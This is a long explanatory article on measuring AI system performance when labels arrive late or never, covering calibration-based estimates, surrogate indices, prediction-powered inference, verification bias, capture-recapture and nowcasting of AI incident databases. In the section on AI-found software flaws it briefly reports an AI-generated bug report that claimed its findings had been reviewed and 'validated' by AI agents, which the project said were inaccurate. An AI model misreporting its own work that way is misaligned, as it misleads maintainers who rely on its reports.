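A classifier that states probabilities also provides an estimate of its own accuracy. Suppose it makes four predictions and gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 of being correct. If the classifier is calibrated, predictions with a stated probability of 0.9 are correct 90% of the time, and so on. Its expected accuracy is then

(0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6) / 4 = 0.75,

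and nobody has had to wait for a label. This is confidence-based performance estimation. The same sums can estimate other measures. If the four numbers are probabilities of fraud and the system flags cases above 0.65, it should catch 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.4 frauds out of an expected 3.0, a recall of 80%.

The method can track some changes in performance. If the easier cases disappear, leaving only those with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, the estimate correctly falls to 0.65.

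This estimate fails under concept drift. Suppose the inputs stay the same but fraudsters change their methods, so that each prediction is 20 percentage points less likely to be correct. The true probabilities of being correct are now 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and true accuracy is 0.55. The classifier receives the same inputs and gives the same four numbers, so the estimate remains 0.75 until late labels can be used to show that the classifier is no longer calibrated.

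*Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022), which used the method to estimate F1 scores, states that the method requires calibrated probabilities and no concept drift. Many classifiers give scores between 0 and 1 that aren't calibrated, so the developer first has to adjust them using cases with known outcomes. In preliminary tests on other real datasets, the method was less accurate when there was concept drift.

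A classifier can also lose calibration when only the mix of cases changes. Suppose that predictions with a stated probability of 0.9 are correct 95% of the time for regular customers and 85% of the time for new ones. With equal numbers of each, the classifier is calibrated on average. If most customers are later new ones, the estimate of 0.9 is too high, even though accuracy within each group has not changed.

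Prati and de Faria combine the method with labels that have already arrived. Each pending case enters the running score with its calibrated probabilities, and the true label replaces them when it arrives. On real data this recovered recall in some settings, but only partly corrected precision, specificity and F1. The probabilities also need recalibrating from the labels that have arrived, which over-represent whichever outcome institutions confirm first. If every label takes longer to arrive than the monitoring window lasts, the score is based entirely on the model's own probabilities.

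### Surrogate outcomes

A different approach is to predict the late outcome from an earlier measurement. Companies do this when they test a product for a week but care about its effect over a year. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) calls the earlier measurement a proxy metric. Athey and colleagues developed the surrogate index, which combines one or more proxy metrics into a prediction of the late outcome.

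Suppose a lender tests a new version of an AI assistant that helps borrowers manage their repayments, randomly assigning each borrower to the old or new version. The lender wants to measure the effect on default within a year, and its early measure is a missed payment in the first month. The calculation has three steps.

1. In old records, the lender finds that 40% of borrowers who missed the first payment later defaulted, compared with 5% of the others.
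2. In the experiment, 10% of borrowers with the old version miss the first payment, compared with 6% of those with the new one.
3. The predicted default rate is 0.10 × 40% + 0.90 × 5% = 8.5% for the old version and 0.06 × 40% + 0.94 × 5% = 7.1% for the new one. The estimated effect is a reduction of 1.4 percentage points, available after one month.

In general, if S is the set of early measures, X the borrower's characteristics and Y the late outcome, the index is

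μ(S, X) = E[Y given S and X],

and the estimated effect is the difference between the average index in the two groups. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the conditions. Assignment in the experiment must be as good as random, given X. The relation between S and Y must be the same in the old records as in the experiment, which concept drift would violate. The remaining condition, called surrogacy, is that once S and X are known, the treatment provides no further information about Y. The early measure must therefore carry the whole effect on the late outcome.

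Surrogacy is the hardest condition to defend for an AI system. If the new assistant gets borrowers through the first month by advising them to borrow elsewhere, missed payments will fall and the index will improve, even if defaults rise. Statisticians call this reversal the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how higher short-term engagement can accompany lower long-term customer retention.

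Using more early measures makes it more likely that together they capture the whole effect. But the same paper shows that surrogacy can fail even then, if an unrecorded factor influences both the early measures and the late outcome. For instance, borrowers with wealthy parents may rarely miss a payment or default. The old records would then exaggerate how much preventing a missed payment reduces defaults.

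*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) tested the index against actual revenue over 18 months. With more than a month of data, the effects estimated with the index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue. Predicting the late outcome was worthwhile, because choosing whom to target by revenue from the first one to six months alone did not detectably improve on the company's existing policy. This was a favourable case because early revenue is part of 18-month revenue, whereas a month of user ratings has no such built-in connection to whether a court later finds that a system discriminated.

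### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends is the best-known proxy to drift away from an official figure. The CDC publishes the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, with a delay of one to two weeks. In 2008 Google began estimating this share from searches, with a delay of about a day. Its researchers had selected 45 queries from 50 million candidates because their frequency matched the CDC's past figures. On held-out data, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

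The model then missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came outside the usual season, and Google revised the model. In the winter of 2012–13, its estimates were at times more than double the CDC's. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2014 that the estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Google stopped publishing them in 2015.

Lazer and colleagues suspected that Google had changed the relation between searches and illness. Its search engine had begun suggesting related queries and showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms, which would produce more flu searches for the same amount of flu. News coverage may also have led healthy people to search for flu. In either case, a correlation measured before the change could not show how accurate the estimates were after it.

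The official data could have corrected the proxy. In the comparison by Lazer and colleagues, Google's estimates had a mean absolute error of 0.486, compared with 0.311 for a projection from the CDC's own delayed figures and 0.232 for a combination of the two. The search data added useful information, but only when analysts kept recalibrating them against confirmed figures. This was possible because the official figures covered every week and were only about two weeks late. With a two-year delay, the correction would be based on an outdated version of the search engine.

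### Prediction-powered inference

An operator can measure a proxy's current error by auditing a random sample. Suppose an AI system has produced 10,000 outputs, and an automated checker flagged 5% of them as harmful. Reviewers examine 500 outputs chosen at random and find that 37 (7.4%) are harmful, while the checker flagged 22 of the same 500 (4.4%). Adding the difference of 3 percentage points to the checker's 5% gives an estimate of 8% for all 10,000 outputs.

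This method is called prediction-powered inference. Let f be the proxy's value for an output and Y the true value, both 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. With N outputs and n audits, the estimator is

(average of f over all N outputs) + (average of Y − f over the n audited outputs).

In a random sample, Y − f has the same expected average as in the full set. Adding the full-set average of f therefore gives an estimate of the average of Y that is right on average, however good or bad the proxy is. This holds even under concept drift, as long as the audits come from the current period. The estimate is 8% instead of the 7.4% in the audits because the sample happened to contain slightly fewer flagged outputs than the full set, and the estimator corrects for that.

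The variance is approximately

Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n.

The first term is tiny when N is large, so the precision depends on how often the checker and the reviewers disagree. Suppose the checker missed 20 harmful outputs among the 500 and wrongly flagged 5 harmless ones. Var(Y − f) is then about 0.049, and the standard error is 1.0 percentage point, for a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 10%. The audits alone would have a standard error of 1.2 points, and reviewers would have to examine nearly 700 outputs to reduce it to 1.0 point without the checker.

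A bad proxy can make the estimate less precise. If the checker flagged 5% of outputs at random, the standard error would be 1.6 points, larger than if the checker were ignored. Multiplying f by a number between 0 and 1 in both parts of the estimator fixes this, provided the number is near 0 when the proxy and the audits are barely related.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) compared its method with treating a model's predictions as true. The 95% intervals from uncorrected predictions missed the true value in all the paper's applications. Using more predictions narrows such an interval but does not move it closer to the true value.

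### Why early labels can't replace the random sample

An operator may already have thousands of labels that arrived early, at no extra cost. These labels can't replace the audit, because when a label arrives can depend on the outcome, as it does for forecasting questions.

Suppose that 800 of the 10,000 outputs are harmful. The checker flags half of these and 100 harmless outputs, for a total of 500, or 5% of all outputs. After a month, half of the harmful outputs have been confirmed through complaints, but only 10% of the harmless ones have been cleared. The operator now has 1,320 labels, 400 harmful and 920 harmless, which is more than twice as many as in the audit. Of these labeled outputs, 30.3% are harmful and the checker flagged 15.9%. Adding the difference of 14.4 points to the overall flag rate of 5% gives an estimated harm rate of 19.4%, when the true rate is 8%.

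The calculated 95% interval would run from about 17% to 21% and would not reveal the bias. If harmless outputs were cleared first, the estimate would be too low instead. Prati and de Faria note that a random audit avoids this bias but yields a smaller sample. Auditing only the outputs that the checker flagged would introduce another bias, since reviewers would never see the 400 harmful outputs that the checker missed.

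A random audit works only if the sampled cases can be resolved. Reviewers can judge immediately whether an answer contains dangerous instructions, and a laboratory can test a random set of samples first, but nobody can obtain a court's ruling early. An expert's prediction of the ruling is another proxy, and the operator can check it only against cases that courts have since decided. Unresolved audits also make the estimate less certain. If reviewers can't settle 25 of the 500, the audited rate could lie anywhere within a 5-point range, which is wider than the sampling error on either side of the estimate.

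Measuring very rare harms requires much larger audits. If one output in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none. The operator can sample suspicious outputs more heavily and weight the results to correct for this, as long as every output has a known, non-zero chance of selection.

### The evidence-sufficiency model

Solozobov's proposal addresses the broader question of whether the evidence available during the blind period, before the labels arrive, is good enough to support decisions about the system. It scores this evidence on four dimensions.

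| Dimension | Example of a weakness |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Most of last month's transactions have no label |
| Freshness | The newest labels describe transactions from March |
| Reliability | The model's past accuracy may no longer apply |
| Representativeness | The labelled transactions differ from current ones |

The model combines the dimensions into a sufficiency score, S, and adds a "decision-readiness gate" that depends on completeness and reliability. Fresh evidence should therefore not be enough if most outcomes are missing. The examples are illustrative.

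Because the labels are missing, the operator has to estimate the loss of sufficiency from proxies. Solozobov lists seven kinds: shifts in the model's scores, shifts in its inputs, its uncertainty, disagreement between models, signs from daily operations, models of how outcomes mature, and automated substitutes for the true label. The study implemented three of them.

The test used about 590,000 card transactions from the IEEE-CIS fraud dataset. Solozobov introduced artificial drift and hid the labels for 30 to 180 days. The combined proxies detected every drift that changed the inputs, over every monitoring period, but missed concept drift that left the inputs unchanged. Sufficiency (S) fell steadily during the blind period, and fell fastest under concept drift. On day 60, S was 0.242 with concept drift and 0.418 without drift.

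The score is hard to use in practice because the evidence deteriorates most under the kind of drift that the proxies can't detect. Solozobov knew which drift was present in the experiment, but an operator who had only the proxies would probably get no warning that S was closer to 0.24 than to 0.42. This is a practical concern in fraud detection, because criminals try to make their transactions look ordinary.

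The evidence is also limited to one dataset with artificial drift and simulated delays. Solozobov did not test which values of S should lead an operator to continue, investigate or shut the system down, and states that each organisation would have to set these thresholds for itself. Until someone tests such thresholds against real failures, the score is more useful as a checklist of what is missing than as a measure of risk. The checklist still has some value because an operator who has to report the share of missing labels can't present an old accuracy figure as current.

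The obvious addition to the seven proxies is a random audit. In the earlier example, accuracy fell from 75% to 55% while the inputs and the confidence-based estimate stayed the same. An audit of 100 random cases has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so it would very probably detect a fall of that size if reviewers could determine the outcomes without waiting for the institution to confirm them.

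## Alerts that are confirmed late or never checked

Some AI systems raise alerts that somebody else has to verify. One system may scan the news and warn of an outbreak, which a health ministry must then confirm. Another may report a security flaw in a program to the people who maintain its code. Health ministries and maintainers rarely have time to check every alert.

Suppose a system has issued 100 alerts, of which an institution has confirmed 30, refuted 10 and left 60 unchecked. Precision, the share of alerts that are true, is 30/40 = 75% among the checked alerts. Across all 100, it could be anywhere from 30%, if every unchecked alert is false, to 90%, if every one is true. The 75% applies to all 100 only if unchecked alerts are true as often as checked ones, but institutions tend to check the most urgent or convincing alerts first. Precision also doesn't count the outbreaks and flaws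 that never triggered an alert.

### Outbreak alerts and official notifications

Barboza, Vaillant and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of Epidemic Intelligence Systems Integrated in the Early Alerting and Reporting*, compared official notifications of H5N1 bird flu with seven systems that search the internet for signs of outbreaks. Their list for March 2010 had 29 events, 14 in people and 15 in animals, reported by the World Health Organization (WHO) or the World Organisation for Animal Health. They classified 788 signals from six of the systems. A signal counted as a detection if it was the system's first mention of a listed event and came before the official report.

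| System | Signals | Events detected (of 29) | Detections as a share of signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthMap | 126 | 11 | 9% |
| ProMED-mail | 37 | 9 | 24% |
| MedISys | 347 | 11 | 3% |
| All six combined | 788 | 21 | 3% |

The other 91% of HealthMap's signals included duplicates, reports that came too late, and events that neither organisation confirmed, so they were not all false alarms. A real outbreak that a government never reported would therefore count against the system that found it. The researchers could not calculate a conventional false-alarm rate, the share of non-events that trigger an alert, because nobody knows how many non-events there were.

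Results were better when the researchers searched the systems' archives for each of the 29 events. Individual systems had reported 38% to 72% of the events before the official notification, and all seven together had reported 93%. Average lead times were 2.2 to 7.8 days for single systems and 10.2 days for all seven combined. But an analyst on duty doesn't know which event to search for, so the earlier, lower figures are closer to what users would have experienced.

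A later paper, *Global Variations in Event-Based Surveillance for Disease Outbreak Detection* (Ganser, Thiébaut and Buckeridge, 2022), found less favourable results when it compared HealthMap and EIOS, a WHO system that combines several such sources, with laboratory counts of influenza in 24 countries. Surges in reports coincided with 175 of 238 outbreaks (74%) but began within two weeks of onset in only 22 (9%). The share of HealthMap's surges that matched a real outbreak ranged from 9% to 100%, depending on the country. The test used only the number of reports, so an analyst who read them might have noticed some outbreaks sooner.

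There is less evidence for some other well-known systems. MaRS's promotional article *How BlueDot spots warning signs of pandemics* credits the company BlueDot with identifying the risk from COVID-19 eight days before WHO. That is a single confirmed outbreak, with no count of misses or false alarms. *Early Detection and Surveillance of Infectious Disease Outbreaks in Nigeria* compares the number of outbreak reports from EPIWATCH, an Australian system, before and after researchers added Nigerian Pidgin search terms. The March total rose from a median of 27 in earlier years to 112 in 2024, but the increase could reflect better detection, more disease or more noise.

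Another EPIWATCH study, *Using Open-Source Intelligence to Detect Early Signals of COVID-19 in China*, looked for early signs of the pandemic after it had begun. Such a search can find missed signals, but it can't show how often similar signals appeared and no outbreak followed.

Some studies of animal disease give unconfirmed signals their own category. *Dissemination of information in event-based surveillance, a case study of Avian Influenza* labels events without an official match "non-official" instead of treating them as false. A quick check can sometimes establish whether a signal is real. *Using EpiCore to Enable Rapid Verification of Potential Health Threats* describes a case from November 2021, when media in Senegal reported rashes among fishermen. Local members of EpiCore, a network of health experts, responded within 24 hours and helped rule out an outbreak.

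### Why lead times flatter

Lead time is the date of the official report minus the date of the alert, so it depends on how quickly officials report as well as on the system. If an alert comes 5 days after an outbreak begins and the official report comes after 15, the lead time is 10 days. If the official report comes after 35 days instead, the lead time is 30 days, although the system is no better. *Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications* (Mondor, Brownstein and colleagues, 2012) found that governments had become faster at reporting outbreaks, which would shorten the lead time of a system that had not changed.

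Average lead time over confirmed outbreaks also leaves out a system's failures. Suppose there are ten outbreaks. System A detects two of them 12 days early and misses the rest. System B detects the same two 12 days early and the other eight 2 days early. B is clearly better, but its average lead time is 4 days and A's is 12. False alarms don't affect the average either, so a program that warned of bird flu in every country every day would have the longest lead time.

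*Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* matched 322 outbreak reports from ProMED-mail with reports from WHO. ProMED-mail's reports came about 4 days earlier on average, but ranged from 37 days later than WHO's to 54 days earlier. Shen, AbdelMalik and colleagues (2026) warn in *Early Detection Intervals for Evaluating Event-Based Surveillance System* that an alert long before the official report may be unrelated to the outbreak.

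One proposal is to judge alerts against the interval between the first genetic evidence of a pathogen in a country and the start of a rise in routine case counts. An alert within that interval could have helped, but a later one would probably have added little. For the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus, the median interval across 117 countries was 28 days. In low-income countries it was 16 days, perhaps because less genetic sequencing let the variant go unnoticed for longer after it arrived. This method does not depend on when officials publish, but evaluators still need to count misses and false alarms.

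### Software flaws found by AI

When an AI system finds a possible software flaw, the finder first lists it as a candidate. A human reviewer may reproduce it before the finder reports it to the maintainers, who decide whether it is real and whether to fix it. The flaw may then receive a public identifier, such as a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record or a GitHub Security Advisory. A finder can calculate a success rate at any of these stages, and the rates differ widely.

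By June 2025 the company XBOW had sent 1,060 reports from its AI agent to programmes that reward people for finding flaws. According to Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, the programmes had closed 886 of these reports and judged 72% of them genuine. The genuine share of all the reports is between 60% and 77%, depending on how many of the 174 open reports are genuine. This range is fairly narrow because most reports had been closed. But maintainers had fixed the flaws in only 130 reports, or 12% of the total.

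Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals of the flaws that its Claude models find in open-source software. The May figures in the table come from VulnCheck, a security company, and from dashboard text that Coopersmith (2026) quoted at the time in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
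| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Fixed, as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |
| Fixed, as a share of candidates | 0.4% | 1.7% |

The dashboard also gives a much higher success rate, 94.2%. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009. That is strong evidence about the reviewed candidates, but they make up only 17% of the total, and the programme prioritises flaws that seem severe. Without any assumption about the rest, the valid share of all candidates could be from 16% to 99%.

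"Confirmed" includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Another 3,225 findings went to maintainers without outside review, and Anthropic says some may be false. In November the company lowered three of its totals after finding that many reported flaws duplicated its other findings, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

Most of a headline figure can come from applying the confirmation rate among checked cases to unchecked ones. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reported a projection of nearly 3,900 severe flaws if the rates among reviewed findings held. By then, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings and confirmed about 1,090 (62.4%) as severe. More than two thirds of the projected flaws were therefore unconfirmed.

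### What the backlog does to success rates

The finder's choice of what to check first can make a success rate too high, but delay can make it too low. In May, Anthropic gave three reasons, quoted by SecurityWeek, for its small number of fixes: many reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally have before publication, some maintainers had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) supports the last reason. Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, estimates that each report takes hours to days to assess.

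The 12% fix rate in November combines old reports with recent ones that maintainers had barely had time to read. If all 629 fixes were for the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, 39% of those flaws would be fixed. If every fix made after that date was for a later report, the figure would still be 6%. The totals are consistent with either case, so a finder should publish the fix rate separately for each month's reports.

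Fix rates also depend on how the finder selects reports. Lbath and colleagues calculate that maintainers had fixed 25% of the Anthropic reports that an outside firm had reviewed and 5% of those sent directly. Maintainers had fixed 94% of the 87 reports from Google's Big Sleep, which sends small numbers of carefully chosen reports. Lbath and colleagues caution that these programmes also differ in the software they examine and in the age and severity of their reports. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe a GitHub and Microsoft pilot whose organisers turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked reports for six projects. Even if maintainers confirmed all 99, the precision of the raw findings would remain unknown.

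A finder's own check cannot replace the maintainers' decision. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) describes an AI-generated report to the project Browser-use that listed ten findings. The report stated that several AI agents had already reviewed the findings and removed false positives, and it marked an attack scenario as "validated". The project replied that the findings were not accurate.

Public records also undercount the flaws that AI systems find. *TitanCA* (2026) reports that by March 2026 maintainers had confirmed and fixed 203 flaws found by the AI system of the same name, but only 118 had CVE identifiers. Lbath and colleagues counted 39,638 CVE records from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026. Records that name an AI system as the finder rose from 268 in all of 2025 to 2,290 in the first ten months of 2026, which is less than 3% of the total for those ten months.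 Most records name no tool, so the true share is probably higher.

The same study found that, in a sample from one large disclosure programme, the median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year since 2016. The median leaves out flaws that are still waiting for a fix, so these figures are less reassuring than they seem.

### Verification bias

Institutions usually check only what a system flags, which causes an error called verification bias. This bias makes sensitivity (also called recall) look too high and specificity too low, as *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains.

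Suppose an AI scanner examines 1,000 software components and flags 100. Maintainers check all 100 and find flaws in 80. They also check a random 90 of the 900 unflagged components and find flaws in 9.

| | Checked components only | Reweighted to all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed and flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Flawed but not flagged | 9 | 90 |
| Sound but flagged | 20 | 20 |
| Sound and not flagged | 81 | 810 |
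| Sensitivity | 90% | 47% |
| Specificity | 80% | 98% |

The right-hand column weights each checked component by the inverse of its chance of being checked, so each checked component that the scanner did not flag counts ten times. The scanner misses more than half of the flawed components, although it seemed to catch 90% of them.

The most widely used correction in medicine, by Begg and Greenes, gives the same answer here through a different calculation. It takes the share of real cases among checked patients with a given test result and applies it to unchecked patients with the same result (*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*). In a study of needle biopsies for breast cancer, the correction lowered the estimated sensitivity from 97% to 86% and barely changed the specificity (*Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*).

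Both corrections assume that cases with the same test result are equally likely to be checked, whatever their true status. Statisticians call data that meet this assumption "missing at random". If the maintainers had picked the 90 unflagged components because they looked suspicious, the reweighted figures would exaggerate how many flaws the scanner missed.

The corrections are also unreliable when checks find very few missed cases, as *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* points out. If the 90 checks had found one flaw instead of nine, the estimated sensitivity would be 89%. It would be 100% if they had found none, and 80% if they had found two.

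### When a decision hides the outcome

With verification bias, somebody could still look up the true outcome. Sometimes, though, a decision prevents the outcome from ever appearing, which researchers call the selective labels problem. The standard example is bail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that a judge who keeps a defendant in jail will never learn whether that person would have returned for trial.

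The response to an alert can also change the outcome. If officials vaccinate a district after an alert and no outbreak follows, the record may show a false alarm even though the vaccination prevented an epidemic. A system trained to count such alerts as mistakes will learn not to issue them in places where officials respond well.

Training only on the visible outcomes can preserve an error indefinitely. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which the model accepts only one type of case, and every case of that type succeeds. The decision-maker therefore sees only successes and gets no evidence about the cases the model rejects.

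*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) states the two conditions that reweighting requires here. First, outcomes must be missing at random given the recorded information, which fails if a judge notices something in court that isn't in the file. Second, every kind of case must have some chance of a visible outcome, which rules out a policy of never releasing a certain group.

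For groups without visible outcomes, researchers have to rely on outside judgement. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, propose filling in some of the missing outcomes using cases on which experts consistently make the same decision. This helps only if the experts are right when they agree. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) addresses a medical version of the problem, in which treatment decisions determine whether anyone observes a patient's recovery. It evaluates models on observed outcomes where these are certain and on experts' estimates elsewhere, and reports results for the two groups separately.

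### Bounds and random checks

The most cautious response is to report the worst and best cases. With n alerts, of which c are confirmed and r refuted,

c/n ≤ precision ≤ (n − r)/n.

For the first example, the range is 30/100 to 90/100. These bounds hold however the unchecked alerts turn out, as long as the completed checks are correct. The width of the range equals the unchecked share, so an institution with a large backlog will get a range too wide to be useful.

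An analyst can narrow the range of possible precision by assuming a limit on how much unchecked alerts differ from checked ones. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops methods for cases where unrecorded factors may influence both the decision to check and the outcome. As a simple illustration, suppose that 40% of alerts were checked and 75% of those were true. If unchecked alerts are between half as likely and equally likely to be true, their precision is between 37.5% and 75%, and overall precision is between 52.5% and 75%. The lower bounds depend on the choice of one half, so the analyst should show how the result changes with other values.

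Checking a random sample of the unchecked alerts replaces the assumption with data. Suppose the institution picks 20 of the 60 unchecked alerts at random and confirms 8 of them, or 40%. The estimate for all 60 is then 24 true alerts, so overall precision is (30 + 24)/100 = 54%, with a 95% interval of roughly 43% to 65%. The 20 checks narrow the range from 60 points to about 22 and show that the original 75% was probably too high.

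To estimate sensitivity, the institution must also check a random sample of cases that produced no alert. For outbreaks, these cases could be districts and weeks without a warning. For software, they would be code in which the AI system found no flaws, though a human reviewer can miss flaws there too. Prediction-powered inference can combine the samples of cases with and without alerts with the system's own flags. Lbath and colleagues rated AI systems by precision partly because nobody knows how many flaws the systems miss in real software.

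### Capture-recapture

Two independent sources can give an estimate of what both have missed. The method comes from ecology, where researchers mark the animals they catch, release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. If the first source finds n₁ real cases, the second finds n₂, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

Suppose one AI system finds 60 real flaws in a program, another finds 40, and 24 are on both lists. The first system found 24 of the second's 40 flaws, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the flaws, there are 60/0.6 = 100 in total. Together the systems have found 76, so about 24 remain unfound.

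The calculation assumes that whether one system finds a flaw doesn't affect the chance that the other finds it. This assumption fails when some flaws are easier than others for both systems to find. Suppose a program has 100 easy flaws and 100 hard ones, and each system has an 80% chance of finding each easy flaw and a 10% chance of finding each hard one. On average, each system finds 90 flaws, and 65 of these are found by both (64 easy and 1 hard). The estimate is then 90 × 90/65, or about 125, although the true total is 200.

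The H5N1 comparison shows how large this effect can be, because the misses can be counted against the official list. If the six systems had missed events independently, all six would have missed about 2 of the 29. They all missed 8, including 7 in animals. An analyst who assumed independence would have greatly overestimated the combined systems' coverage.

Independence is especially doubtful when AI finds the flaws. Stenberg attributes duplicate reports to different people running the same tools, and Lbath and colleagues mention a flaw in the PHP programming language that three parties reported within six weeks in October 2026. Two lists made with the same model would overlap heavily, which would suggest that few flaws remain even if the model misses a whole class of them.

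False alarms cause the opposite error, making the estimate too high. Markovic (2026), in *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings*, reports very little overlap between AI security tools. Suppose that two tools each list 100 findings and share 10, about 5% of the 190 distinct findings. The formula gives an estimate of 100 × 100/10 = 1,000 flaws. But if only 20 findings on each list are real, including the 10 shared ones, the estimate is 20 × 20/10 = 40. The lists must contain only confirmed cases for this reason, and the population must also stay the same while both sources search it. Analysts could use the same method to estimate how many AI incidents are missing from two separate databases, provided that neither copies from the other.

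## Counting AI incidents when reports trail events

The best-known public records of harm from AI are the AI Incident Database (AIID), which contributors and editors compile by hand, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which is compiled by software. Both rely mainly on news reports, and no authority has to confirm an entry, so the counts depend on when journalists learn of an event and whether they write about it.

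### How the databases are built

Anyone can submit a news article, legal filing or social media post to the AI Incident Database (AIID) through a web form. Editors review each submission and either attach it to an existing incident or create a new one. They accept reports of alleged harms and near-harms to people, property or the environment that involve an AI system. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) counted 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in a March 2025 copy of the database, with 1 to 58 reports per incident.

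Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that the seven most frequent submitter names, one of them "Anonymous", accounted for more than 70% of the 657 incidents in the AIID in May 2024. One person had submitted 23%. If such a contributor has less time to submit reports one month, the count can fall even if the amount of harm hasn't changed.

The OECD monitor uses a news platform to group articles about the same event, and language models to sort the groups into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and irrelevant news. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor, compared with 1,460 incidents in the AIID.

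The monitor counts some incidents more than once. Its software processes articles in a rolling four-day window, so an article that appears weeks later, such as one about a lawsuit, can become a separate incident. In the AIID, editors can add the same article to the original incident as backfill. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about general patterns, 1 match remained for 2024 and 3 for 2025.

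### From harm to database entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe an incident's route into a database as a funnel with six stages. The table's right-hand column applies the stages to a credit-scoring model that unfairly penalises people in certain postcodes, a case based on one of their examples.

| Stage | What has to happen | How the case could drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Somebody can detect the harm | Applicants never learn that the model marked them down |
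| Attribution | Somebody recognises it as a failure of AI | Applicants blame the bank's staff |
| Recording | Somebody makes a record, and it survives | The bank replaces the model and deletes its logs |
| Disclosure and reporting | The record reaches someone who reports it | The only auditor has signed a confidentiality agreement |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | The only article is in a language that few contributors read |
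| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | Editors decide that the article describes a pattern, not an incident |

Some cases are lost at each stage, and the losses compound. If 70% of cases passed each of six stages, only 12% would reach the database. The share also varies greatly by type of harm. A fatal crash involving a self-driving car in the United States is very likely to be recorded, while slow or diffuse harm to people with little access to the press is less likely to be.

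Each stage also takes time. Attribution, for instance, may have to wait for a court case. A nowcast can adjust for these delays, but not for cases that drop out before they are counted.

### Why recent months mislead

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged the AIID, the OECD monitor and a third database, AIAAIC, into 9,001 incidents in *Whose Risks Count?*. They could determine when the harm began for fewer than half of these incidents. Where they had both dates, the database date was a median of 117 days after the harm began, and a quarter of the gaps were longer than 485 days. Charting incidents by when the harm began will therefore make recent months look safer than they were. Using the database date instead places old harms in recent months.

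Most AIID contributors submit articles they happen to read, so more news coverage brings more submissions and can make a period look worse. The database can also generate coverage. In early 2026 an AIID blog post described fraud using deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI) as "a default business model", and four days later a *Guardian* headline attributed a similar finding to a "study".

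The two errors can offset each other. Suppose 20 incidents happen every month, journalists normally cover half of them, and half of this coverage appears by the end of the month. The count is then 5 for the latest month and 10 for older months. If a scandal leads journalists to cover every incident in the latest month, its count is 10 and looks normal. Once the late reports arrive, the count rises to 20 and the month looks twice as dangerous as usual, although the number of incidents never changed.

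### A correction borrowed from public health

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to correct AIID counts of two kinds of incident for delay, use and news attention.

| | Autonomous vehicles | Deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 75 | 296 |
| Reports | 565 | 1,114 |
| Period | July 2014 – February 2025 | March 2017 – September 2025 |
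| Typical delay | Mean of 170 days | Median of 1 day, mean of 17 days (after 2021) |
| Nowcast window | 6 months | 4 months |

They measured each delay by subtracting the incident date from the report date. They discarded negative delays, which usually indicate a wrong date, and delays of more than five years. Together these typically made up 8–13% of the records. Of the three distributions they compared for the remaining delays, the log-normal fitted best. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the delay follows a bell curve, so most delays are short but a few are extremely long.

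The researchers then scaled up the counts for recent months according to the share of reports they expected to be missing, much as the chain ladder does. They corrected only the months within a nowcast window, whose length they set at the 95th percentile of the observed lags, and treated older months as complete.

After also adjusting for use and attention, they assigned each month to one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence", "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated". The phase depends on how far the month's risk is from the average and whether it is rising.

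### Testing the delay model

For autonomous vehicles, the log-normal model has the parameters μ = 2.84 and σ = 2.59. Abraham and colleagues do not state the unit, but if it is the logarithm of days, then

median delay = e^2.84 ≈ 17 days

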